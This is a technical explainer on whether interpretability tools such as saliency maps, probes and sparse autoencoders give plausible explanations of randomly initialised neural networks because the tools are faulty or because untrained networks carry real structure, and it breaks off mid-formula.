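# Do explanations of random neural networks show faulty tools or real structure?

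## What a random-network test is and why its result can be read in two ways

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, a program sets the weights to random numbers. Training then adjusts them a little with each example until the network can do something useful, such as name the object in a photograph or predict the next word of a text. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows or can work it out just by looking at the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure.

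Explanation tools take a neural network and return a description of what it represents or computes. The description can be a picture, an accuracy figure, a list of features with English labels, or a diagram of an algorithm. One way to check such a tool is a randomisation test, which runs it on both a trained network and a random one and compares the results. A random network is one whose weights still have their initial random values or have been replaced with fresh random draws. Several very different tools have produced explanations of random networks that look about as good as their explanations of trained ones.

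Hardly any explanation tool can return an empty result, even for a network that has learned nothing. A method that colours pixels by importance gives every pixel a value, whatever the network, and a method that reports an accuracy always has some accuracy to report. So "failure" in this literature usually means that a tool produced a plausible explanation where the researcher expected none, and much of the argument is over whether that expectation was right.

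### Networks and tools in plain words

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks in the transformer, the usual design for language models. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, then applies some simple further operations and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every input.

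A saliency map is a picture that highlights the parts of an input that a tool rates as important to the output. A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. The network stays fixed during this training.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. It starts without any list of properties to look for. Each unit is called a latent, and researchers often treat it as a candidate feature. SAEs are motivated by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains the hypothesis that a network can do this as long as each feature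 is active only rarely. Because an SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, a language model usually writes the explanations of them. The automated interpretability score then measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from its written explanation.

Causal methods change a network's activations and observe how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, a researcher copies internal activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often the resulting output matches the prediction of a proposed algorithm. The researcher also needs an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of that algorithm.

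### The dead salmon

The best-known check of this sort comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon into a functional MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small cubes, or voxels, and the analysis tests each voxel separately for a change in signal during the task. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity. With that many tests, noise alone would produce about eight false hits on average. The standard software also smooths the image first, which makes the signals in neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so false hits can form a cluster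 that resembles a brain region. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

Bennett and colleagues reported in their 2010 journal article of the same title that 193 of 260 relevant studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had applied such a correction, so about a quarter had not. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, the study began as a fun trial and nearly went unpublished.

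The salmon served as a null model, a comparison system that lacks the thing a claim is about but is otherwise as similar as possible. The scanner, photographs and software were real, and only the living brain was missing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks and defines it narrowly as a case where a researcher runs a full analysis pipeline on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, and the pipeline still returns an explanation. Its opening demonstration runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights, and tests for components of the activations that correlate with whether the review is positive. Some pass p < 0.05. This case matches the salmon because the correlations are individually weak and the usual correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

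The comparison fails for the cases that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls harder, where an effect is large relative to chance and unremarkable only relative to a randomised network. The photographs never reached the salmon's brain, so the scanner's readings were noise with respect to them, and a second session would presumably have shown activity in other voxels. A random network does receive its input, and each layer transforms it by a fixed rule, so the same sentence produces the same activations each time. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, grant that such a network arguably "still performs a basic form of computation", for instance by preserving structure in its inputs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, likewise point to earlier work in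 which untrained networks were useful for tasks such as removing noise from images.

Bennett's remedy therefore does not work for random networks. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes results that arise by chance, but a random network's activations really do depend on its input, and more data would only make that dependence more statistically significant. Most of the disagreement is about what "relevant" means in the definition above. A random network has no mechanism for judging film reviews, but it does have one for passing along information about the words, so whether it counts as a dead salmon depends on what the explanation is claimed to show.

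### Five words in three dimensions

For example, suppose a vocabulary has five tokens: cat, dog, Paris, seven and ran. Each token is represented by a list of one 1 and four 0s, so cat is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), dog is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Multiplying a token's list by a fixed matrix of random numbers with three rows and five columns picks out one column of the matrix, which gives the token a point in three-dimensional space. One random draw might give the points below.

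| Token | Its three activations | Score on its own reader | Best score on another token's reader | Third number minus the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.5, −1.2, 0.3) | 1.78 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| dog | (−0.8, 0.4, 1.1) | 2.01 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| Paris | (1.4, 0.6, −0.2) | 2.36 | 0.88 | −2.2 |
| seven | (−0.3, −0.7, −1.5) | 2.83 | 0.24 | −0.5 |
| ran | (0.2, 1.3, 0.9) | 2.54 | 1.35 | −0.6 |

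A reader for "dog" multiplies the incoming activations, number by number, by dog's own three numbers, adds up the products, and outputs "dog" if the sum exceeds 1.5. Each of the other four tokens has a reader built the same way. Every token scores at least 1.78 on its own reader and at most 1.35 on any other, so all five readers are always right, even though the matrix was never trained.

These readers closely resemble the latents of a sparse autoencoder. There are five of them for three dimensions, which is superposition, and only one is active at a time. A language model given the explanation "active on the word dog" would predict the dog reader's activity perfectly. This depends on sparsity. If tokens could arrive in arbitrary blends, certain mixtures of cat, seven and ran would land on the same point as a mixture of dog and Paris, and every reader would give the same output for both.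 Heap and colleagues make the general point that if sparse features *z* produce the data as *Dz*, then multiplying by any further matrix *W* gives *WDz*, which is again a mixture of the same features along new directions.

In the dog reader example, the word "dog" can be recovered from the activations, as anyone can check by hand, but the network didn't learn the word, because it was never trained. So a researcher who finds the same latent in a trained network can't conclude from this alone that training produced it. It is still correct to report that the activations carry the word in either network.

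The last column of the table shows the danger of interpreting recoverability too generously. Subtracting the first two numbers from the third gives a positive result for cat and dog and a negative result for the other three tokens. This makes a perfect animal detector for the whole vocabulary, even though nothing about animals went into the matrix. Such a detector is easy to find because a plane can produce 30 of the 32 possible ways of sorting five points in three dimensions into two groups. If a sixth word, horse, were added with its own random column, it would fall on the animal side only half the time. The dog reader recovers something present in the activations, whereas the animal detector reflects a grouping that someone chose.

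### Three states of affairs behind an equal result

In a randomisation test, a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if a tool's output depends on what the network learned, this should change the output substantially. They illustrate this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, explained by its gradient, which is how fast the function's output changes with each input. The gradient is (w₁, w₂), so redrawing the weights changes the explanation. When a tool's output stays much the same, they infer that the tool is insensitive to the weights and of no use for tasks such as debugging a model.

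Whether that inference is valid depends on what stayed the same. T(f, x) is the tool's output for network *f* and input *x*, and *m* is the score or comparison a researcher uses to judge that output. An equal result means that *m* is about the same for the trained and the random network.

T may not depend on *f* at all. A saliency method could in effect be an edge detector, a classical image-processing routine that marks sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector draws the same outline of a given picture whichever network is being explained.

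T may instead depend on *f*, but only through something that the two networks share, such as the architecture or the way both pass their inputs along. The readers for the five tokens are of this kind. Unlike an edge detector's output, their results would change if the shared property were destroyed. For example, no reader could separate dog from ran if the matrix sent both words to the same point.

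The two outputs may also differ in ways that *m* is too coarse to detect. Adebayo and colleagues found this with some saliency methods. After they had randomised much of the network, the maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the rank correlation between the signed maps from before and after randomisation had already dropped to zero.

A plausible explanation of a random network can be read in two ways. The tool may be unreliable because it or its score does not track the model, as when the tool is effectively an edge detector or the score is too coarse. Alternatively, the tool may have correctly reported something the network has without training. An equal result on trained and random networks does not by itself favour either reading. Non-identifiability, one of four failure modes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, is a further complication because several incompatible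 explanations may fit the evidence equally well.

An unequal result is also less informative than it looks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient for calling a method's output an explanation, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and output the resulting noise would pass, because changing the weights would change the noise.

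Extra comparisons can help decide between the two readings. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines graph-based models of the Earth system, compares the explanation of a trained network with those of five randomised copies, the copies' explanations with one another, and both kinds with the raw input. A tool whose output never depended on the network would give identical explanations for all six networks, and a tool that mostly copied its input would give explanations that closely resembled the input. Integrated gradients, a common saliency method, did neither. The trained network's explanation was always less similar to the random copies' explanations than those were to one another, and the spatial patterns had almost nothing in common with the input. So training changed the explanation. Each random copy had its own freshly drawn weights, so the copies' explanations must have resembled one another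 for some other reason, which could be the architecture, the input or the distribution from which the weights were drawn.

### What each kind of randomisation removes

"Random network" can refer to the product of several procedures, and getting the same result on random and trained networks means something different for each. The first three procedures in the table below come from Heap and colleagues, who worked with Pythia, a family of language models whose initial, untrained weights are available. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists the redrawn block, the rotation and the shuffled labels among its null models. Adebayo and colleagues retrain on shuffled labels in their second test.

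| Procedure | What it destroys | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Original initial weights | Everything training did, including the embeddings and the overall size of the trained weights | Architecture, the input and its statistics, the scale of the initial draw |
| Weights redrawn with matched mean and variance | The learned pattern inside every weight matrix, including the embeddings | Architecture, input, and the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
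| The same, with trained embeddings kept | The learned pattern in the layers between the input and output tables | Also the trained word vectors, and with them which words lie near which |
| One block redrawn | What that block learned; later blocks also receive unfamiliar activations | Every other trained weight |
| Activations rotated at one layer | Any match between a feature and a single neuron | All distances and angles, so a freshly trained linear probe can do as well as before |
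| Labels shuffled for the probe | The pairing of inputs with labels | The whole network, its activations and the share of each label |
| Training labels shuffled, network retrained | Any general rule that links inputs to labels | Architecture, input, and a trained network that has memorised the wrong labels |

The right random network to compare against depends on the claim being tested. Consider the claim that a language model's middle layers compute which words are place names. The model's original initial weights are too easy a comparison, because the trained embeddings alone may separate place names from other words, so the trained model could do better without any help from its middle layers. Randomly redrawing the layers' weights while keeping the trained embeddings does test the claim. A rotation would be useless here because a linear probe could still read the information, but it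 is a sensible null for the claim that one particular neuron stands for Paris.

Heap and colleagues also ran the reverse control, which removes the input's structure and keeps the trained layers. They replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, so "dog", for example, no longer had a stable vector.

Even "full randomisation" can leave much of the trained network unchanged. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises the weights of the convolutional and linear layers in two image classifiers, working from the output towards the input until all of these layers have new weights. The normalisation parameters keep their trained values. In the classifier that is a transformer, the positional embedding and the attention mechanism's query, key and value weights, which govern how information moves between parts of the image, also keep theirs. If a saliency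 map looked the same before and after this randomisation, the resemblance could come from the input, the architecture, or the trained weights that were not replaced.

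## The view that the tools do not respond to the model

The unreliable-tool reading began with saliency maps for image classifiers. People use these maps to learn what a network relied on, for example whether a network that diagnoses scans used the tumour or an irrelevant mark at the edge of the image. A map can only help with this if it would have been different had the network learned something else. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of shuffling the diagnoses in a set of CT scans and training a second network on the shuffled set. If the second network produces the same maps as the one trained on the true diagnoses, the maps do not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

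The argument does not assume what a correct map looks like, which is an advantage because nobody knows the correct map for a real classifier. It relies only on the fact that every tool has invariances, meaning changes to the network or the data that do not affect the tool's output. Many invariances are harmless, but one that conflicts with a particular job makes the tool unsuitable for that job.

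### The 2018 tests

Most saliency methods start from the gradient of the network's score for a class with respect to each pixel. They differ in how they use this gradient, and sometimes in how they treat the ReLU, an operation between layers that keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

| Method | How it computes the map | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
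| Gradient | How fast the class score changes with each pixel | Map changes (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients, as a coarse heat map | Map changes (pass) |
| Gradient × input | The gradient times the pixel's value | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged on a path from a blank image to the real one, times the pixel's difference from the blank | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
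| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, except that negative values become zero at every ReLU on the way back | No change (fail) |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | No change (fail) |

Adebayo and colleagues ran these methods on Inception v3, a large convolutional network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. They also trained two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and thumbnail pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In the cascading test, they replaced the weights with random values one block at a time, working down from the output layer, and recomputed the maps after each step. Inception v3 took 17 steps, and because they also replaced its normalisation parameters, nothing learned remained by the last one. In a separate test, they randomised a single layer and kept the others, to find out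 which layers a map depended on.

The team compared the maps with four measures. Two are rank correlations, which rank the pixels by importance and compare the rankings, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, spread and joint variation of small patches. The fourth compares the directions of local edges in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, the team compared real maps of 50 images with Gaussian noise, and all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

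Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset, and it hardly mattered which layer the team randomised. The team also applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays. The map for the trained network was practically indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

The results were less clear for the methods that passed than for those that failed. Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed among the highest, along with that of the two methods that failed. A researcher using only SSIM would have had trouble distinguishing Grad-CAM from those two.

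For the shuffled-label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained the small networks on randomly permuted labels until they got more than 95% of the training examples right. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Maps from the gradient, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, changed a lot. Guided backpropagation's maps also changed visibly, but they still marked most of the digit as relevant. Someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

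The team's comparison with an edge detector includes a small calculation for a network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel are active. The pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform region, so the map is flat there, but the pattern changes at an edge, and the map changes with it. The outline therefore comes from sliding the filter, which is part of the architecture, and appears even when the filter is random.

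### How guided backpropagation rebuilds its input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation in particular gives good pictures of random networks because it partly reconstructs the image.

A toy case with a patch of two pixels and eight filters shows how this happens. Each filter has two weights, one per pixel. The four possible pairs of weights are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each pair occurs twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. This stands in for a random draw, in which all directions and both signs are about equally common. A filter is active if the sum of its weights times the pixel values is greater than zero.

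Suppose the patch is (1, 0), a bright pixel beside a dark one. Both copies of (1, 1) and of (1, −1) are active, and the other four filters are off. The ordinary gradient is the sum of the active filters, each multiplied by its output weight. The two copies of each filter have opposite output weights, so they cancel and the sum is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation first sets the negative output weights to zero, which leaves (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the original patch at twice the brightness. If the patch is (0, 1) instead, the same set of filters gives (0, 2). Flipping the sign of every output weight, to represent explaining a different class, changes neither guided backpropagation result.

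In a real network the cancellation is only approximate, but the steps are the same. In the forward pass, the ReLU selects the filters that point roughly towards the patch. For random Gaussian weights with standard deviation *c*, the average contribution of a filter *w* to a patch *y* (zero if the filter is off) is *c*/√(2π) · *y*/‖*y*‖, because the components at right angles to the patch average out. In the backward pass, the ReLU makes the selected filters all count positively. Without it, their output weights would average zero and the sum would be noise.

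Nie and colleagues state the result as a theorem. In a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, the map approximates the input, whichever class the researcher chooses. The formula preserves the pattern of each patch but not its contrast, because *y*/‖*y*‖ has length one however faint the patch is. The map therefore looks much like the input but is not an exact copy.

Small filters matter because covering a small patch takes fewer random draws than covering a whole image. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a clear picture of a cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. On a smaller version of the image, even 70,000 hidden units did worse than 64 convolutional filters. In tests on 10,000 images with VGG-16, a standard image classifier, guided backpropagation's maps barely depended on the class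 being explained, whether the network was trained or random. In another test, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda made the trained VGG-16 classify it as a busby. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

This derivation strongly supports the unreliable-tool reading because it doesn't rest on one similarity score. But the maps in the same experiments did change with training. The guided map reproduced every fine detail of the image in the random VGG-16 but dropped much of the background in the trained one, because trained filters respond to edges and other particular patterns and block the patches that lack them. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights from the bottom up and left the rest random, the maps kept changing until the last block of convolutional layers had its trained weights. Loading trained weights into the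 layers above made almost no difference. Guided backpropagation therefore responds to the weights that determine which parts of a picture get through, but not to those that turn these parts into a class.

### Signs, black pixels and the input multiplier

Before the main paper, the same group published a shorter one, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It compared saliency maps for 200 images per dataset and found that those of random and trained networks looked alike and were also similar by rank correlation. The group conjectured that a saliency map may mostly reflect a network's lower layers, and that the architecture may shape what those layers compute so strongly that training adds little. They cited earlier work in which the features of random convolutional networks were good enough for a simple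 classifier.

On this account, the tool could be correctly describing something that both networks have. Nie and colleagues' experiment supports the first half of the conjecture for guided backpropagation by showing that the lower layers determine the map. It counts against the second half as a full explanation, because trained and random lower layers produced visibly different maps.

In *A Note about*, a reply to the short paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced one of the similarities to the scoring. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from a blank image, here a black one, so a black pixel gets exactly zero in any network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and the short paper dropped the signs of the values before ranking them, which put these zeros at the bottom. Two maps of the same digit therefore shared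 nearly 80% of the ranking, whichever networks produced them. Two random positive vectors have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are set to zero in the same places. The later paper's calibration against noise could not have revealed this, because noise has no shared zeros.

Sundararajan and Taly redid the comparison on 50 digits. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer, or to zero if they kept the signs. The remaining 0.4 can also be explained simply, because multiplying the same image by two different random vectors gives results that correlate at 0.424 when signs are ignored. They tested only integrated gradients on MNIST, and they say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy. The main paper then reported the correlations both with and without signs.

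Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran integrated gradients on Inception with and without the final multiplication by the input. They randomised the network from the top down, drawing new random weights ten times per layer. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation was little more than half as high, and the maps looked random from the third layer on. But rank correlation was close to zero for both versions once the last layer was random, so the same method on the same network could pass or fail depending on the measure.

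The result did not carry over to text. For a version of BERT that the team had trained further to judge film reviews, the typical similarity was near zero with or without the multiplier. Each word's importance is the sum of the importance values for the hundreds of numbers in its embedding. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think that positive and negative values cancel in that sum, and that an embedding has no visible outline to pass on. Most of their comparisons show a single input, with a check on ten, so the sizes of these effects are rough.

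They also measured infidelity, the error in using a map to predict how the output changes under small changes to the input. For Inception with the multiplier, it rose from about 2.8 before randomisation to over 12 million midway through the cascade. For BERT, it stayed tiny throughout. They suspect that the random weights made Inception a much less smooth function, and note that this depends on how one draws the weights. A rough function has noisy gradients, which produce dissimilar maps. A method can therefore pass the randomisation test partly because the random network is rough.

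### Pictures with more than one object

MNIST images contain only a digit on a black background. If a random network passes its input along reasonably well, the correct saliency map for it might highlight the digit, and so might the correct map for the trained network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that similar maps are then no evidence for or against the method. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object each, may have the same problem.

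They put this in causal terms. The task is a confounder, a common cause that can hide or mimic an effect, because it determines both what training does to the network and which pictures the researcher uses for the comparison. Researchers should therefore compare trained and random networks across several tasks, not just the usual ones. They built tasks in which they knew what the network had to look at, and tried the plain gradient, which had passed the 2018 tests, and guided backpropagation, which had failed them.

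In the simplest task, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify which ones. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In the next task, each picture held a digit and either a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing extra. One network learned to classify the digit and another the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Its maps for a random network showed neither pattern.

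The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. One photograph came from five classes that determined the label, and the other from five classes that the network had to ignore. Yona and Greenfeld trained a ResNet-18, another standard classifier, to about 77% accuracy on the pairs. Its guided map showed only the espresso. The maps of a random ResNet-18 covered both photographs, as did those of a ResNet-18 with ordinary ImageNet training but no training on the pairs. The comparison with the ImageNet-trained network is the most useful, because it links the change in the map to what the network learned about this task, rather than to training in general.

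All of this evidence consists of example maps, and Yona and Greenfeld give no similarity scores. A few clear examples are still enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation's output is independent of the model, but they are consistent with Nie and colleagues' account. If training on the pairs made the convolutional layers block baboons, a method that reconstructs whatever gets through would show only the espresso. It would presumably show the espresso for any class, including the wrong ones, but these experiments did not check that.

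### What top-down randomisation leaves in place

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two tests. In an occlusion test, a researcher replaces the 30 regions that a map rates highest with blurred copies, one after another, and measures how the network's score for the class changes. The faster the score falls, the better the map has identified what the network used. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. So did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. In the randomisation test, the order was reversed.

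Several members of this team had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their explanation of the conflict can be judged on its merits.

The test rewards low similarity, so it favors noisy maps. SSIM contains the factor (2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_AB is the covariance of two map patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a map is pure noise, its covariance with any other map is zero, so the factor is close to zero and the map gets a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove corresponding results for rank correlation and squared error, so using either of these measures instead would not have helped. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, which may be one reason the gradient does so well in the test.

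The other part is that the randomised network keeps some trained layers, because randomisation starts at the top and reaches the lower layers only in the last steps. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map has to rate the lake as unimportant both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower part of a VGG-16, randomised everything above it five times, and found that LRP maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not grass or water.

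Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose a unit with random weights sums two groups of activations of the same size, and those in one group are at least five times as large as those in the other. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most 1/2 − arctan(5)/π, or about 6%, by Binder and colleagues' formula. If the weak group has nine times as many members, the bound is about 17%. So the regions that excite the trained lower layers will usually dominate the map, whatever the weights above them.

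The overlap is even larger in some architectures. In a ResNet, for example, skip connections carry activations around a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one late convolutional layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores. Since the network had barely changed, a good map should have stayed nearly the same.

These arguments account for similarity in the early and middle steps of the cascade. They explain much less about the last step, when no trained layer remains and guided backpropagation still failed. The occlusion test is also imperfect. Binder and colleagues concede that it feeds the network implausible pictures. Blurring also removes texture and edges in particular, which would probably hurt most classifiers, so an edge detector might do well on this test too.

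They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but advise using the test only to tell whether randomisation affected the maps. If two methods both pass, ranking them by how much their maps changed favours the noisier one. They also suggest excluding from the comparison any pixels to which the network doesn't respond and any part of the map that comes through a skip connection. Both exclusions depend on the details of the architecture, which makes the test much less appealing than the original.

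### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the check in nearly its 2018 form. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) proposes new saliency methods, randomises the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG-16, and takes the low similarity of the maps as proof of an "exceptionally strong dependence on the learned weights". Binder and colleagues warned against ranking methods this way, and all the convolutional layers kept their trained weights. *Playing the network backward* randomises nearly the whole network, but one of its two measures is rank correlation without signs, which Sundararajan and Taly had objected to. This choice should cause less distortion on photographs than on MNIST digits, because photographs have far fewer black pixels.

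*FedXCrop* (2026) randomised a network that recognises crop diseases from photographs of leaves, starting at the top, and reports how closely the explanation maps for 40 images of apple leaves correlated with the originals at each step. With only the classifier randomised, the correlation was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 after the last feature block was also randomised, but fell to 0.32 after the next blocks were. With the whole network random, it was 0.26, not far from Grad-CAM's 0.18.

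*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad "partly fails" because low-level image structure determines much of its map. The figures better fit the explanation that SmoothGrad depends on trained features. Low-level structure is in the photograph and survives every step, so a map that mostly copied it should have stayed similar to the end. SmoothGrad's maps changed when the middle of the network changed, roughly as one would expect if the method depends on trained features, because the network still had most of them during the first two steps.

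A tool can also pass the check and still find structure in a random network. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies CRAFT, which extracts recurring visual concepts from a classifier, to a ResNet-50 with random weights. For the class "chain saw", the concepts differed drastically from those of trained models, which *Sparks of Explainability* counts as a pass. But the random network's concepts mostly grouped image regions by colour, and a random network plausibly does carry information about colour. The tool seems here to have both responded to the weights and reported structure that needed no training.

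### What failing the test shows about a tool

Guided backpropagation is known to fail because it rebuilds the parts of the image that get through the convolutional layers and nearly ignores the step from there to a class. A guided map is therefore poor evidence about why a network assigned one label rather than another, however convincing it looks, and it would be a mistake to show one to a radiologist as the reason for a diagnosis. It may still be fair evidence about which parts of a picture the network has discarded, as in the espresso and baboon pair.

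For integrated gradients on MNIST, much of the reported failure came from the similarity score. The rest came from multiplying by the image, which a user can leave out. For SmoothGrad on the apple leaves, the high similarity appeared while most of the network was still trained and disappeared as more of it was randomized. Reporting only that a method "failed" does not distinguish these cases. It would help to know at which step the maps stayed alike, whether the score kept the signs, and whether the map changes for a different class.

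A failure also does not show that the map is inaccurate for the random network. Adebayo and colleagues allow that an explanation that ignores the weights might still depend on the architecture and give useful information about it. They would restrict such a tool to tasks for which knowing the architecture is enough. That excludes debugging a trained classifier, and most people who look at a saliency map want to know about the trained classifier.

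## The view that untrained networks have structure to find

Even a perfectly accurate explanation tool would have something to describe in a random network, so on the real-structure view, a tool that found nothing would be faulty. The network's weights are random, but they define a fixed function, and its inputs are far from random. Photographs contain edges and large uniform areas, and most distinct words in a text are rare. A fixed function of structured inputs usually has structured outputs, so an accurate description of the activations should include that structure.

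If the structure comes from the inputs, then destroying the inputs' structure should hurt a tool's results more than destroying the weights does. In the Pythia experiments of Heap and colleagues, scores did fall to about chance once each token lost its stable embedding. The results should also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. They offered this explanation after the fact, but it is what we would expect if the structure is real.

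### Why a linear map keeps sparse features

Suppose each input *x* is a list of numbers built from a larger set of features:

x = Dz + ε

Here *z* lists how strongly each feature is present, and almost all of its entries are zero. Each column of the dictionary *D* is the direction that belongs to one feature, and *ε* is a little noise. There are more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which makes this a case of superposition. Multiplying by any matrix *W* gives

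Wx = W(Dz + ε) = (WD)z + Wε

The list *z* is unchanged, so the same features are present with the same strengths. Feature *i* pointed along column *dᵢ* and now points along *Wdᵢ*. If the noise had covariance Σ, it now has covariance WΣWᵀ. The output therefore has the same form as the input but a new dictionary, so a sparse autoencoder trained on it could in principle find the same features again.

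For example, take three features in two dimensions with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a matrix *W* with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying each direction by *W* gives the new directions (2, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, −1). An input that contains only the second feature, at strength 3, is (0, 3). Multiplying it by *W* gives (3, 3), which is 3 times the second feature's new direction.

The algebra holds for every matrix, so the data always keeps its form, but the features may become unreadable. If both rows of *W* were (1, 1), for example, the first two features would both point along (1, 1), and nobody could tell them apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind can recover each one to a stated accuracy.

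A random square matrix tends to make two directions overlap more, though it almost never merges them completely. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√256, or 0.06. Each multiplication by a random 256 × 256 matrix adds roughly 1/256 to the average squared cosine, so the typical cosine rises to 0.09 after one matrix and about 0.2 after ten. Features would therefore become harder to read in a deep stack of random linear layers. A transformer slows this because each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it.

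### What a ReLU layer adds

Real networks also apply nonlinear operations such as the ReLU, so the derivation above does not cover them. A ReLU can lose information because it sets every negative number to zero, but it can also make features easier to read.

Two rare features can share a single dimension, with the first appearing as a positive number and the second as a negative one. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear decoder can account for at most half of each feature's variance, while a decoder with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer. A random ReLU layer is likely to contain such decoders by chance. Units with a positive weight respond only when the number is positive, which usually means the first feature is present. Units with a negative weight respond to the second feature in the same way. Eight random units include both kinds more than 99% of the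 time, and a linear decoder placed after them can then separate the two features better than one applied to the original number.

As a visual example, Heap and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of three features from a distribution that mostly gives small values and occasionally very large ones. They reduced these to two dimensions with a random matrix and passed the result through a random network with eight hidden ReLU units. A plot of the inputs has long arms where one feature dominates. The outputs also have arms, with fewer points between them, which suggests that a random network might even sharpen sparse structure. This is only one example, though, with very few dimensions.

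There is also a more general theory. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, asked what a random layer followed by a ReLU does to the distance between two inputs. Their formula had a sign error, which Gulcu and Güngör (2019) corrected in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*. For inputs *x* and *y* at an angle θ, the corrected average squared distance after the layer is

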